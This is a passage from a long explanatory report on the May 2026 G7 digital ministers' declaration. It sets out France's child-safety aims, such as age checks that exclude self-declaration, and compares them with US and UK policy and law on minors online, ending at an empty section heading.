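# US and UK resistance to French child-safety commitments in the G7 digital declaration of May 2026

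## How the G7 negotiates a digital declaration, and what France wanted from this one

The G7 is an informal group of seven large advanced economies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part. France held the rotating presidency in 2026 and wanted the group's digital ministers, who met in Paris on 29 May, to make joint commitments on protecting minors online. Shortly before the meeting, Politico reported that France disagreed with the United States and the United Kingdom over how firm those commitments should be. An unnamed French official said the two countries were trying to "water down" the text, according to DCNews' *SUA și Marea Britanie intră în conflict cu Franța pe tema siguranței*, a Romanian summary of the report. The ministers still adopted a declaration on 29 May, along with seven principles on minors.

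No draft of the Paris declaration is public, so it is hard to tell whether anyone weakened the text. France's aims are easier to establish, because French ministers and President Emmanuel Macron talked about them from February on.

### From first draft to adopted text

The G7 has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or court. It began in 1975 as a French initiative in response to the first oil crisis, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *G7* (2026). The country in the chair does the work of a secretariat by proposing the themes, writing the drafts and calling the meetings. The French economy ministry did this for the digital ministers in 2026. For example, France wrote a paper on what "open source" means for AI models, and the other members approved it, according to the press kit for the Paris meeting, the Direction générale des Entreprises' *Présidence française du G7 filière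 numérique* (2026).

Officials negotiate for months between the first draft and approval. France held four rounds of talks between February and May, with online sessions in between. If a government has not accepted a word, or has not decided, the word stays in square brackets until everyone can accept it or someone removes it. Japan's communications ministry has posted what appears to be a late draft of the previous digital declaration, which the G7 (2025) ministers adopted in Montréal in December 2025. Its lines are numbered so that delegates can refer to them, and the list of guests in the opening paragraph has "the Republic of Korea" in square brackets. The final text of the G7 (2025) declaration, on the Canadian government's website, still lists Korea, but without the brackets. The open point was probably minor, perhaps only whether Korea would attend. Brackets around a phrase about age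 checks would likewise mean that at least one government had not yet accepted it.

Negotiators should have settled most of the wording before the ministers sit down. The timetable for 29 May allotted seventy minutes to the protection of minors, starting at 15:40, and then ten minutes to adopting the declaration, which is enough time to approve a text but hardly enough to write one. The guest countries (Brazil, India, Kenya, South Korea and Switzerland) had their working session after the adoption.

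"Sherpas", the leaders' personal representatives, negotiate leaders' texts in the same way. ThePrint's *World dysfunction is taking the 'group' out of the G-20 summit* describes "all-night negotiations over square brackets and the placement of commas". Sometimes the sherpas cannot finish. Boehm (2019), writing from a Canadian point of view, recalled that the heads of government joined their sherpas in a heated debate at the 2018 Charlevoix summit.

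Every member must agree to a text before the G7 can issue it, so a single government can block a sentence, and the others often drop it. In March 2025 the United States resisted the idea of a two-state solution for Israel and the Palestinians in a statement by the G7 foreign ministers. Earlier drafts had stressed the importance of a two-state solution, but the final draft did not mention it, according to Deccan Herald's *G7 diplomats reach deal on joint statement for ministers to approve*.

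Negotiators can also rename a contested theme, as they did in the Paris talks with the environmental impact of digital technology. In February France had announced "sustainable technological development" as one of its digital themes. The French economy ministry later said that even the heading "environmental impact of digital technology" had been a "red line" for the United States, according to AFP's *IA, cybersécurité, mineurs* (2026). In the declaration the G7 ministers adopted, the theme became "the resilience and resource efficiency of the digital sector". Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, admitted afterwards that she would have liked to go further, but called it "a huge step" that the Americans had agreed to recognise the subject as worth discussing, as Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online* reported. French officials found environmental questions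 the hardest of all to agree on, harder than child safety, according to Herrero (2026), in *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech, regulating Big Tech*.

A qualifier can also limit a commitment, though less noticeably. The Paris declaration supports the free flow of data between countries while "respecting applicable legislation" on privacy and data protection, so no member has to change its law.

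If the gap is too wide for any of this, the host can publish a statement in its own name. Koch (2017), in *Have the G7 or G8 Leaders Ever Agreed Not to Issue a Communiqué?*, counted five summits in a row, from 2002 to 2006, at which the host leader issued a statement summarising the discussion. (The group was called the G8 from 1998 to 2013, when it included Russia.) At other summits officials negotiated a common text, often until a few hours before publication. She knew of no year in which leaders had prepared a declaration and then failed to agree on it at the summit. Hosts in other groups have also issued their own texts in an emergency. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the host of the 2018 Asia-Pacific summit in Port Moresby did so without everyone's agreement when the United States and China fell out over trade. A chair's text commits only the chair. Reluctant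 members know that a host that has announced a priority in public will usually accept weaker wording to avoid that outcome.

Parliaments do not ratify G7 declarations, and courts cannot enforce them. In the principles on minors, the G7 (2026) ministers promise only to work towards a safer digital space. Governments still negotiate the wording because others use it later. e-Enfance, the French child-protection association that runs the 3018 helpline, took part for several months in discussions alongside the official talks and now wants the principles to become "effective obligations and operational tools". Jason Oxman heads ITI, an American trade body whose members include Apple, Amazon, Google and Nvidia. He told AFP the day before the meeting that he hoped the governments would agree to regulate only where it was "vital and necessary". This case fits well with Boehm's general view that the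 G7 worked rather well as an instrument of influence but had room to improve at solving the world's problems.

### Age checks and safe defaults

Age assurance is any method of establishing or estimating a user's age, such as checking a scan of an identity card or estimating age from a selfie. The term appears in the adopted principles, according to the notes to editors in UNICEF's *First-ever G7 principles to protect children online*.

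Under self-declaration, the service accepts whatever birth date the user enters, so a nine-year-old who types 1990 as her year of birth gets in. According to the French press kit, 67% of French children aged eight to ten report having a social network account, although the networks generally reserve their services for people over 13. The kit gives no separate source for the number, and some of those children surely have an account with their parents' help. Even so, the figure suggests that self-declaration does little to enforce the age limit.

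Safety by design means building protection in from the start, so that neither the child nor the parent has to look for it. For example, a 13-year-old's new account would be private by default, with messages from strangers switched off. e-Enfance's list of safety-by-design measures includes protective default settings, parental controls, limits on features that encourage compulsive use, better control of recommendation systems and more transparency from the platforms.

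A service needs some idea of which users are minors to give them safer settings, unless it gives everyone the same settings. If typing in a birth date is no longer enough, adults also have to provide some evidence of their age, because the service can only identify children by checking everyone. Age assurance is therefore a privacy issue as well as a child-safety one, which explains why official texts tend to qualify the term with language about proportionality, privacy and rights.

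### Earlier refusals

France had reason to expect trouble from both countries. In February 2025 it hosted an international AI summit in Paris, which closed with a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Some sixty countries and organisations signed, including the other five G7 members, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Vice-President JD Vance had warned the summit that too much regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said it did not sign because the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

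The May 2026 press kit describes the Paris summit as having reached "broad consensus" on the opportunities and challenges of AI, without mentioning that the US and UK did not sign its statement. The summit is a useful precedent for who might object to a G7 declaration, but a poor guide to the consequences. France could publish the 2025 Paris statement without the two countries because it did not require unanimity, whereas a G7 declaration needed their agreement.

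Macron had faced that problem in 2019, when France last held the presidency. The year before, President Donald Trump had withdrawn American support from the Charlevoix communiqué hours after its release. Macron dropped the usual joint communiqué for his summit in Biarritz. Diplomats disagreed about his motives. One from a G7 country blamed a lack of focus in Paris and called the French way of setting priorities "very abstract", according to BuzzFeed News' *Trump Keeps On Disrupting G7 Summits*. Another official said that France would still try to get the Americans on board, but that there were limits to what it would concede. The Lowy Institute listed digital regulation, along with trade, climate and Iran, among the subjects that divided the United States from the other members that year.

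The 2026 presidency took the opposite course and sought a digital ministers' declaration that every member would endorse. In the press kit, France describes the G7 as a place for "pragmatic coordination" and for defending effective multilateralism. Because the declaration needed unanimous support, any member could veto the passage on minors.

### February to April 2026

Child protection was a French priority from the beginning. On 3 February, the economy minister, Roland Lescure, presented the priorities for finance and digital affairs in Paris with Le Hénanff and the governor of the Bank of France, François Villeroy de Galhau (G7 Research Group, *G7/8 Digital Ministers Meetings*). The four digital priorities were AI security, AI use by small companies, sustainable technological development and the protection of children online (Newman and Coin-Deleau, 2026, *France says digital G7 priorities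 include security, AI uptake, children's safety*). The fourth was still only a topic, without specific commitments. On 18 February, Le Hénanff called for scientific contributions, and better evidence remained an aim until the end of the project.

Macron was more forceful the next day at an AI summit in New Delhi. He argued that children should not encounter online what the law forbids in the real world, and said that "children's protection against AI and digital-related abuse" would be one of the presidency's priorities, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Says Social Media Curbs for Youth Will Be G-7 Priority* (2026). He also asked India to join a "coalition of the willing" and to protect children under 15 from the harmful effects of social media, as Outlook Business' *French President Macron Calls On PM Modi to Ban Social Media* (2026) reported. The phrase suggests that he did not expect every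 country to join. He was already pursuing a minimum age with whichever countries wanted one, alongside a G7 text that needed the agreement of all seven members.

France pursued the first track mostly through the EU. In mid-April Macron invited European leaders, including Pedro Sánchez of Spain, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and representatives of Italy, the Netherlands and Ireland, to a video call to push for a coordinated approach to banning social media for minors, according to Reuters' *Macron to host call with EU leaders on social media ban* (2026). The call was about a "digital age of majority", the age from which a young person may open a social media account. The EU was also working on age-verification tools, and an expert panel was preparing recommendations, according to *Macron, other EU leaders step up push for social media age restrictions* (Brandstätter, 2026). On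 the 16 April call, Macron said that platforms should bar children under 15 outright and that parental consent, which many European countries were considering, was not enough, according to Xinhua's *Macron for stricter EU rules on children's social media access* (2026).

On the G7 track, France also announced in April that it would use its presidency for a "common protection framework" for children online. This phrase is the most important in the dispute, but it comes from Politico's report through summaries in other languages, which differ slightly. According to Gândul's *SUA și Marea Britanie, în dezacord cu Franța privind protecția copiilor online*, another Romanian summary, France meant to "promote" such a framework, while DCNews wrote that it meant to "create" one. The Ukrainian site LB.ua, in *США і Британія сперечаються із Францією щодо посилення безпеки дітей в інтернеті* (2026),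 wrote that Paris planned to use the ministers' meeting itself to create a "common system of protection". Nobody has identified the original French statement, so its wording and speaker are unknown.

The framework France asked for could mean either common rules with duties for companies or a common vocabulary and a list of good practices. Under the second meaning, the seven principles of 29 May would be more or less what France had requested. Anyone who complains that the principles were diluted has the first, stronger meaning in mind.

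### The rules France already had

In the press kit, French ministers base the initiative on European and national rules dating from 2022 onwards. These rules give a fair idea of what the ministers would have liked others to accept.

The oldest is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on the duties of online platforms. It requires platforms that minors can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security, but does not specify how. The European Commission supplied much of the detail in its guidelines of July 2025. These recommend, for instance, that platforms make minors' accounts private by default, and they reject self-declaration as a way of checking age. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform has complied with the law.

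The child-safety provisions of France's SREN law of May 2024 (French initials for "securing and regulating the digital space") are narrower. They let Arcom, the media regulator, set a technical standard for age checks on pornographic sites and act against sites that fail to meet it, up to having them blocked.

The press kit also cites a joint declaration on children's rights in the digital environment that 23 states signed at the Paris Peace Forum in 2022.

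The French parliament was also still considering a bill on social media when the digital ministers met. The bill, written by the deputy Laure Miller, would set a digital age of majority at 15 (FW.MEDIA, *Protection des mineurs*, 2026). Stéphanie Yon-Courtin (2026), a French member of the European Parliament, wrote in March that the French parliament was about to adopt it, with a view to enforcement from September 2026. But the two chambers had still not agreed on a text in May, and the prime minister did not convene a joint committee to find a compromise until 9 July (Hôtel de Matignon, 2026).

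Press accounts from May differ on how strict the bill was. Gândul and DCNews described a ban on social media for children under 15. LB.ua described a ban that would apply only without parental consent, the arrangement Macron had spoken against in April. The chambers still had not agreed on a final version, so neither description could be checked against one.

Even France's closest partners did not share its preferred minimum age. Yon-Courtin recalled that the European Parliament had voted by a very large majority in November 2025 for a common European minimum age of 16, with access to some platforms from 13 under parental control. She was also uneasy about the growing number of national initiatives. The EU had not yet settled on one age, so the G7 was unlikely to agree on one.

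A G7 call for proper age checks instead of self-declaration would have repeated existing European guidance for four of the eight participants, since France, Germany and Italy were already subject to the DSA and the European Commission had written the guidelines itself. France probably hoped to extend that guidance beyond Europe. French officials state this ambition openly for AI, writing in the press kit's chapter on safe AI that the EU's legal framework must now extend its influence beyond Europe's borders so that nobody gains an advantage from laxer rules. They are less direct in the chapter on minors, where they describe the aim as bringing the world's main economies together around a safer approach.

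### The education ministers' communiqué

The G7 education ministers discussed the same subject on 19 May, ten days before the digital ministers met. The resulting text is easy to mistake for a first agreement among the seven. *Le plan du G7 pour rendre internet moins dangereux pour vos enfants*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, presented it as a common roadmap, with the great powers uniting to make the internet safe for minors.

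The document has a more modest title, "Communiqué of the French Presidency". According to the University of Toronto's G7 archive, which republished *G7 France* (French Presidency of the G7, 2026), the presidency prepared it before the meeting. French officials therefore wrote in advance that ministers "acknowledged", "reaffirmed" and "committed". The text has no signatures and does not record the other members' consent. Other governments may well have been content with it, but the document is evidence of what France wanted the meeting to conclude.

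Few of them would have had reason to object to the communiqué. It calls for schools to monitor the use of digital technology in class, for teachers to equip children to handle online media critically, and for children to have culture, art and sport as alternatives to screens. The risks it lists include age-inappropriate content, harassment and harm to attention and mental health. It sets no age limit, requires no age checks and places no duties on companies. Education ministers have little power over social networks in any case. The closest they come to such measures is a statement that schools cannot bear the responsibility alone and a call for continued international cooperation.

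### What the press kit lists

The chapter on minors in the press kit of 29 May is the fullest public statement of France's aims. It supports the case for acting with evidence that 99% of French 11- to 17-year-olds use at least one online platform, and that the 3018 helpline received 124,500 reports in 2025 of cyberbullying, sexual content spread without consent, and threats of violence. It also reports that 91% of 18- to 24-year-olds on social networks and video platforms come across violent, hateful or otherwise unsuitable content, though this figure covers adults and doesn't measure children's exposure. French officials attribute the risks partly to business models that depend on attention, with recommendation algorithms and interfaces that exploit cognitive biases to keep people on the service for longer.

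The kit then lists three aims for the principles. One is that members should recognise the risks minors face: forbidden content, malicious contacts, addictive features, and effects on physical and mental health. Addictive features are the most pointed item, because naming them places some of the blame on how companies build their products.

They should also set out what a safe digital space for minors consists of, and here the French wishes become concrete:

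- settings that protect minors' privacy and security and reduce the risk of addiction;
- age checks "excluding self-declaration";
- parental controls that are easy to use;
- prevention of problematic use, and efforts to raise awareness;
- closer scientific cooperation.

The remaining aim is to commit states and digital companies to take the necessary measures against known risks and newer ones, such as certain uses of generative AI. The French verb is *engager*, which can mean anything from binding someone to getting them involved. Because the text has no legal force, it can only be a political commitment for states, and it is not quite that for companies, which took no part in the negotiations.

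The item on self-declaration is the toughest demand in the chapter because it is the only one that rules something out. Many services have relied on self-declaration, so a government that rejects it is telling companies that their present practice is unacceptable. Supporting good parental controls involves no such criticism. The chapter's opening summary of objectives omits the item, which appears only in the longer version two pages later.

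The press kit's date limits its value as evidence. It came out on 29 May, the day of the meeting, after the last round of talks. It already describes the principles as adopted, although its own timetable puts the adoption at 4:50 p.m. It therefore shows France's aims as French officials chose to present them once the bargaining was nearly over. If France had asked for more in February or April and later dropped it, the kit would be very unlikely to mention it.

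None of the three aims includes a minimum age for social media, although Macron had pressed for one in New Delhi and on the call with European leaders, and the French parliament was debating one. French officials may have judged from the start that the United States would never endorse a minimum age, or they may have raised it in the working meetings and dropped it there.

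## Where the United States and the United Kingdom stood on child safety online by May 2026

American policy was hard to reconcile with a minimum age set by governments. The Trump administration wanted technology companies to offer protections for children and parents to decide how their children used the companies' products. British policy was closer to French policy. The United Kingdom already had a law requiring platforms to protect children, and its government had just consulted the public on banning under-16s from social media. Published policy therefore largely explains an American objection to France's text, but a British objection is more surprising.

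### Parents first in Washington

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of recommendations to Congress from 20 March, opens its chapter on children with the principle that AI services and platforms "must take measures to protect children" while giving parents control over their children's digital lives. The accompanying announcement, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), describes parents as "best equipped" to manage their children's digital environment.

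Most of the White House's recommendations concern tools. It said that parents should be able to manage a child's privacy settings, screen time, accounts and exposure to content, and that companies whose AI services minors are likely to use should add features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It also asked Congress to confirm that existing children's privacy rules apply to AI, including the limits on collecting children's data to train models or target advertising.

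The framework also supports a mild form of age assurance. It recommends that Congress require methods that are "commercially reasonable" and protect privacy, and its only example is "parental attestation", in which a parent vouches for the child's age. France wanted age checks that excluded self-declaration. Parental attestation differs from self-declaration because someone other than the child makes the statement, but the service still relies on a person's word unless it also checks that the person is the parent. A child who can enter a false birth date can probably also pose as a parent.

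The White House also asked Congress to avoid vague standards on permissible content and "open-ended liability", which could lead to excessive litigation, and to create no new federal body to regulate AI. The chapter on children doesn't address a minimum age, endless feeds or recommendation algorithms, partly because the framework is about AI and fits chatbots better than platforms like Instagram. Still, the administration chose children as its first subject and left out addictive design, except for the screen-time controls it wanted for parents.

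David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, defended the approach at a technology conference in Washington on 24 March. He called parental empowerment the administration's "North Star" on child safety, according to Route Fifty's *GOP policy leads highlight child safety as key step* (2026). Critics had said this put too much of a burden on parents. Sacks called the criticism "nonsensical" and asked, "Do you want the government to decide what kids should see?", as reported in the Institute for Family Studies' *The White House and Republican Lawmakers Are Still at Odds* (2026). He was about to leave his post, though he would continue to advise the White House. The policy remained in place after he left, and an official described it to Politico in much the same terms two months later.

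### Federal rules already in force

The administration did accept binding duties for platforms where the harm was specific. Its favourite example was the Take It Down Act, which Melania Trump had championed. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from a victim, along with any identical copies they know of. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, started to enforce the removal duty on 19 May, ten days before the Paris meeting. The week before, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had written to fifteen companies, including Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline, according to the FTC (2026).

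The 48-hour limit is demanding and more specific than anything France proposed for the G7. But the duty begins only after someone has posted an image and the victim has complained. It protects adults as much as children, and it doesn't affect how a company designs its feeds or sets up a 13-year-old's account.

The other main federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), covers personal data about children under 13. A service aimed at children must inform parents and obtain "verifiable parental consent" before it collects such data. A service for the general public has the same duty only if it actually knows that it is collecting data from a child. COPPA is probably the main reason the large networks set their own minimum age at 13, but it does not forbid younger children from having accounts. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with the FTC's amended COPPA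 rule, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

Under COPPA, a general-audience site has no obligations to an eleven-year-old user if it doesn't know her age. But if it tries to find out, for example by asking for a selfie, it may break COPPA's rule against collecting a child's data without a parent's consent.

The FTC addressed this problem on 25 February 2026 in a policy statement that its commissioners approved by two votes to none. It promised not to take action against general-audience and mixed-audience services that collect personal data solely to determine a user's age, provided they meet certain conditions. They must use the data for nothing else, delete it promptly, keep it secure, and tell parents and children what they collect. They may share it only with third parties they have reason to trust with it. They must also take reasonable steps to choose a method that is likely to give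 reasonably accurate results, and asking users to type in a birth date probably doesn't meet that condition.

Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, called age verification technologies "some of the most child-protective technologies to emerge in decades". So the Trump administration did not oppose age checks. The FTC removed a legal obstacle for companies that wanted to use them, but did not require them.

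### The bills before Congress

The American proposal closest to the French aims was the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). The version the Senate passed in 2024, by 91 votes to 3, would have required platforms to take reasonable care to avoid design features that expose minors to self-harm, substance abuse or sexual exploitation. According to a summary by CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, platforms would also have had to give minors the strongest privacy settings by default and let them switch off "addictive" features. The bill died in the House of Representatives, where Republican leaders, like digital rights groups, feared censorship.

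Most of the later argument has been about the "duty of care", the obligation to take reasonable steps against harm from features such as endless scroll and algorithmic recommendations. Supporters consider it key to holding companies accountable. A general duty can cover features that nobody foresaw when Congress wrote the law. It also leaves courts to decide what was reasonable, and the White House warned in March against that sort of open-ended liability.

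House Republicans removed the duty of care from their version of KOSA. On 5 March 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the KIDS Act, a package that included this version, by 28 votes to 24. Every Democrat on the committee voted against the package, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026). They objected to the missing duty of care and to language that would stop states from passing stronger laws of their own. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat, said the bills would leave children less safe online than they already were. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman, replied that a lack of consensus was no excuse for doing nothing.

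The package was more specific about chatbots. A provider would have to tell children they were talking to an AI system and advise them to take a break after three hours of continuous chatting. Its chatbot could not pose as a doctor or therapist. If a child mentioned suicide or self-harm, the service would have to supply a crisis hotline, Representative Erin Houchin said in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup Recap*.

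On the same day, the committee approved the App Store Accountability Act by 26 votes to 23. Such proposals make app store operators identify minors so that each app doesn't have to. Representative John James compared app stores to corner shops, which already have to meet such a standard. The companies disagree, largely according to who would have to do the work. CEPA reported that Meta wanted to make app stores and operating systems responsible, which in practice means Apple and Google. Google replied that such a rule would miss desktop computers and shared family devices. Both points have some force, but both companies have a stake in the outcome.

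The Senate passed COPPA 2.0, an update of the children's privacy law, by unanimous consent in March (on 5 March according to Axios, 16 March according to Route Fifty). The House had not taken it up by late March, and Guthrie had withdrawn his own version from the committee's agenda so that talks with the Democrats could continue.

None of these bills was law when the digital ministers met in Paris in May, so American negotiators had no federal law on addictive design to cite. The KIDS Act, which was advancing in the House, did not include a duty of care, the strongest form such a law could take. The Washington Times (2026) had predicted that the bill would struggle to pass the House without Democratic support. It passed by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June, a month after the meeting, still without a duty of care, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026).

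### State laws and the First Amendment

Most new American law on the subject comes from the states. More than a dozen have strengthened protections for minors' data, required platforms to verify ages or taken enforcement action, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Juggles Kids Privacy And Innovation Push* (2026). State attorneys general can also enforce COPPA, a federal law. Their powers to investigate whole industries are broadly comparable to those of European regulators, as Ledger pointed out in *Transatlantic cooperation on protecting minors online* (2026).

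The US First Amendment, which protects free speech, limits what states can do. Nebraska and Vermont drafted their age-appropriate design codes to withstand legal challenges, partly because technology companies had used the amendment to challenge California's code. Vermont's legislators present their rules as product safety. A rule that, by default, stops strangers from finding or messaging a child governs how a service works, so it is easier to defend in court than a rule about what people may say on the service.

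Age checks are harder to defend, because an adult who is asked for an identity card may decide not to read a lawful website. Some federal courts have struck down age-verification laws on free-speech and privacy grounds, and NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, keeps bringing cases. In June 2025, however, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic sites to verify age. According to Ledger, the law survived because its scope is narrow. It requires proof of age only for material that is obscene for minors, and it does not directly regulate what adults may say.

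The Texas ruling probably gives only limited support to a social media age limit. Most of what people post on a social network is lawful for a 14-year-old to read, so a state that requires age checks to use the network restricts a great deal of protected speech, by minors as well as adults. An American government could therefore support age checks for pornography with some confidence, but could not be sure that a court would accept them for a whole network. If the administration had endorsed network-wide checks in a G7 text, it would have made a promise it might not have been able to keep at home.

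The White House and the states were also in conflict over who should regulate AI. In its March framework, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", while leaving states free to enforce general laws that protect children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. Officials and Republican lawmakers were considering attaching a moratorium on state AI laws to a child-safety bill, according to a Washington Post report cited by Route Fifty. The previous summer, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from another bill. Tony Samp, who leads AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper, expected a moratorium to make a child-safety package harder to pass.

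The American delegation in Paris represented the administration, whose position was more cautious than many states' laws and the bill that 91 senators had voted for in 2024.

### American complaints about European and British law

The administration had objected to foreign platform laws since its first weeks. Vance told the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025 that he was troubled by reports of foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America could not accept this, according to CBS News. He criticised the DSA for its "massive regulations" and for policing so-called misinformation. He complained that Europe's privacy rules meant endless compliance costs for smaller firms, VOA reported.

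Vance made an exception for children, though, saying it was one thing to stop a predator from preying on a child online and "something quite different" to stop an adult from reading an opinion that a government considered misinformation. By that standard, a G7 text confined to protecting minors should have been acceptable to him. But France based its proposals for children on the DSA, which covers both child protection and misinformation.

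Ferguson made the free-speech complaint in more legal detail in a letter to Apple, Alphabet and other companies on 21 August 2025. He warned them about the DSA, the Online Safety Act and the Investigatory Powers Act, a British surveillance law (Insurance Journal, 2025). In the letter, which the FTC published, he repeated a congressional finding that the DSA encourages companies to censor speech even outside Europe. He put the word "protect" in quotation marks when he described the Online Safety Act as requiring platforms to protect users by finding and removing illegal content. He was also worried about reports that the British government had demanded weaker encryption.

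Ferguson argued that a large company may apply a British or European rule to Americans even when no law requires it to, because one set of rules for the whole world is cheaper than a separate set for each country. He thought foreign governments might be counting on this, and warned that the practice could break American law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and in his view users don't expect a company to censor them to please a foreign power. A company that weakened its encryption for the same reason, after promising its customers security, might also be deceiving them.

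He did not mention children in the letter, but the laws he objected to contain Europe's and Britain's main child-protection duties, and he made no exception for those duties. A cautious company would have had some reason to hesitate before giving American teenagers the settings it had designed for British ones.

In December 2025, the State Department imposed visa bans on five people whom Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused of leading "organized efforts to coerce American platforms" to suppress American views. One was Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner, whom Under Secretary Sarah Rogers called the "mastermind" of the DSA. Breton called the ban a "witch hunt", according to DW. Two others were Imran Ahmed, a British citizen who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and Clare Melford, who co-founded and ran the Global Disinformation Index.

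Experts who met to compare the two sides' rules were less pessimistic. Ledger, writing in January 2026 after roundtables that the Atlantic Council helped organise, found wide agreement on the need to protect children. Lawmakers in Europe and the American states preferred rules on design to rules on content, and both were particularly concerned about unknown adults contacting children. Ledger may well be right about the policies, but the organisers wanted more transatlantic cooperation, and the participants did not have to negotiate a text on behalf of Rubio or Vance.

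### Duties under the Online Safety Act

The United Kingdom left the EU before the DSA existed and wrote its own law, the Online Safety Act of 2023. It requires platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to children, and to act on their own initiative against illegal material, such as child sexual abuse content. Platforms must also use "highly effective" age assurance that respects privacy to keep children away from certain legal material, including pornography and content that encourages suicide. The U.S. Department of State's *U.S.-UK Joint Statement on Child Online Safety* (2024) summarises these duties.

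A typed birth date can hardly count as highly effective, so on this point the British had already accepted at home what France wanted from the G7. The Act is narrower in scope, though. It requires strong checks to keep children away from the most harmful content but does not bar a 12-year-old from having an account.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, supervises the platforms and has supplemented the law with detailed guidance. Larger and riskier services must meet stricter requirements. The data-protection authority has its own code for services that children use. Protective default settings are central to that code, as they are to the European Commission's guidelines. Ledger noted that the British law and the DSA have much the same logic, since both make companies responsible for their systems and mostly do not regulate individual posts.

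In February 2026, the British government proposed a law that would give companies 48 hours to take down abusive images shared without the victim's consent, the same limit as in the American Take It Down Act. Prime Minister Keir Starmer also promised to bring all chatbots under the Online Safety Act to close gaps that let them generate or share child sexual abuse content, according to Global Relay's *G7 nations agree on common approach to protect children online*.

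### The British consultation

Earlier in the year the UK government had also opened a consultation on further measures, amid growing concern about the effects of social media on children's sleep, concentration and mental wellbeing. The consultation asked about possible bans or curfews for under-16s, restrictions on features such as infinite scrolling, and stronger parental controls, according to the government's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*. It closed a few days before the Paris meeting, after thousands of children, parents and experts had replied.

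These options differ in how much they would ask of companies and families:

- A ban for under-16s would go a year further than the French bill.
- A curfew would let teenagers keep their accounts but close them at certain hours. The service would have to know who was under 16, as it would with a ban.
- A limit on infinite scrolling would change the product itself. A company could avoid age checks by applying the limit to everyone, though it would then lose some of the time that adults spend on the service.
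- Stronger parental controls would leave the decision with families, as the White House wanted.

The British government was thus asking about measures ranging from one stricter than Macron's policy to one Sacks could have supported. On 29 May it said only that it would respond "in the very near future", and the decision came in June. Its ministers therefore went to Paris without a settled position on a minimum age or addictive features, and any firm G7 wording on either would have pre-empted the government's decision. They did have a settled position on age assurance for harmful content, which British law already required.

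### The joint statement of October 2024

The United States and the United Kingdom had once agreed on a joint statement about child safety online. They issued it on 10 October 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, on the sidelines of that year's G7 meeting on industry, technology and digital affairs. They based their case for action on surveys in which nearly 40% of American children aged 8 to 12 and 63% of British children aged 8 to 11 reported using social media.

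The U.S. Department of State published the full text, and much of it would have suited France in 2026. The two governments called safety by design "fundamental" to children's wellbeing online. They supported strong default privacy settings, limits on targeted advertising and better access to platform data for independent researchers. They also planned a joint working group and wanted to develop "shared principles, and global standards" with other countries, an aim close to that of the G7 project of 2026.

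But the wording was soft. The governments said platforms had a "moral responsibility" to protect children and only encouraged them to "go further and faster". They mentioned age assurance only when describing British law and did not mention a minimum age. They introduced their list of design measures with the words "as appropriate". Even with a Democratic administration in Washington, the two countries had agreed on aims but avoided new obligations.

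It is unclear how much the statement still mattered by May 2026. It had no legal force and no expiry date, so a change of president did not automatically end it. But some of the American policies it cited were Biden's own, including an executive order on AI that Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The White House did not mention the statement in its March framework, nor did the British government when announcing the Paris agreement. There is no public sign of what the working group was doing by then, if it was still meeting.

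In it, the two governments noted that companies could choose to extend the protections of the Online Safety Act to children around the world, as a way to improve those children's safety and privacy. Ten months later, Ferguson was warning companies against applying British rules to Americans when no law required it. He was writing about censorship and encryption, and might have said that private accounts for teenagers were a different matter. Still, the American government had gone from recommending that companies apply the British rules worldwide to treating this as a possible offence.

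### France, the United States and the United Kingdom compared

The table shows national policy just before the Paris meeting. France did not include its preferred minimum age in its published aims for the G7.

| | France | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age for social media | 15, in a bill still before parliament | None in federal law; the White House wanted parents to decide | None in law; consultation on a ban for under-16s just closed |
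| Age checks | Wanted checks that exclude self-declaration | FTC encouraged them; White House would accept a parent's word; some states require them | "Highly effective" checks compulsory for the most harmful content |
| Addictive design | Named it as a risk and wanted protective settings | Screen-time tools for parents; no duty of care in the House bill | Consultation on limits to features such as infinite scrolling |
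| Who carries the duty | Companies, with states also making commitments | Companies provide tools and some safeguards; parents decide how to use them | Companies, under Ofcom's supervision |

The three governments were closest on age checks. All wanted companies to know more about their users' ages, but they differed over how reliable the method had to be and which services had to use it. France and the United Kingdom were both at least considering limits on addictive design features, whereas the White House had not proposed any limit on the features themselves.

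The hardest disagreement is in the last row. Macron did not accept parental consent as an alternative to an age limit, whereas the White House wanted parents to decide. Ministers could write a sentence that gave both companies and parents a role, but France and the United States would still have given different answers if a company and a parent disagreed about whether a 14-year-old should have an account.

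## Politico's report and the last days of negotiation

Politico published its report around Wednesday 27 May, two days before the ministers met in Paris. No copy of the original article has been found, so this account relies on summaries in Romanian and Ukrainian. Gândul published the fullest summary and DCNews a similar one, both in Romanian. LB.ua published a shorter one in Ukrainian on 27 May. The only original wording available is "water down", which DCNews left in English.

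The summaries are good evidence that governments were still arguing over the declaration that week, including over child safety. The claim that the US and UK were trying to weaken the text has much weaker support, because only one person made it.

### Who told Politico what

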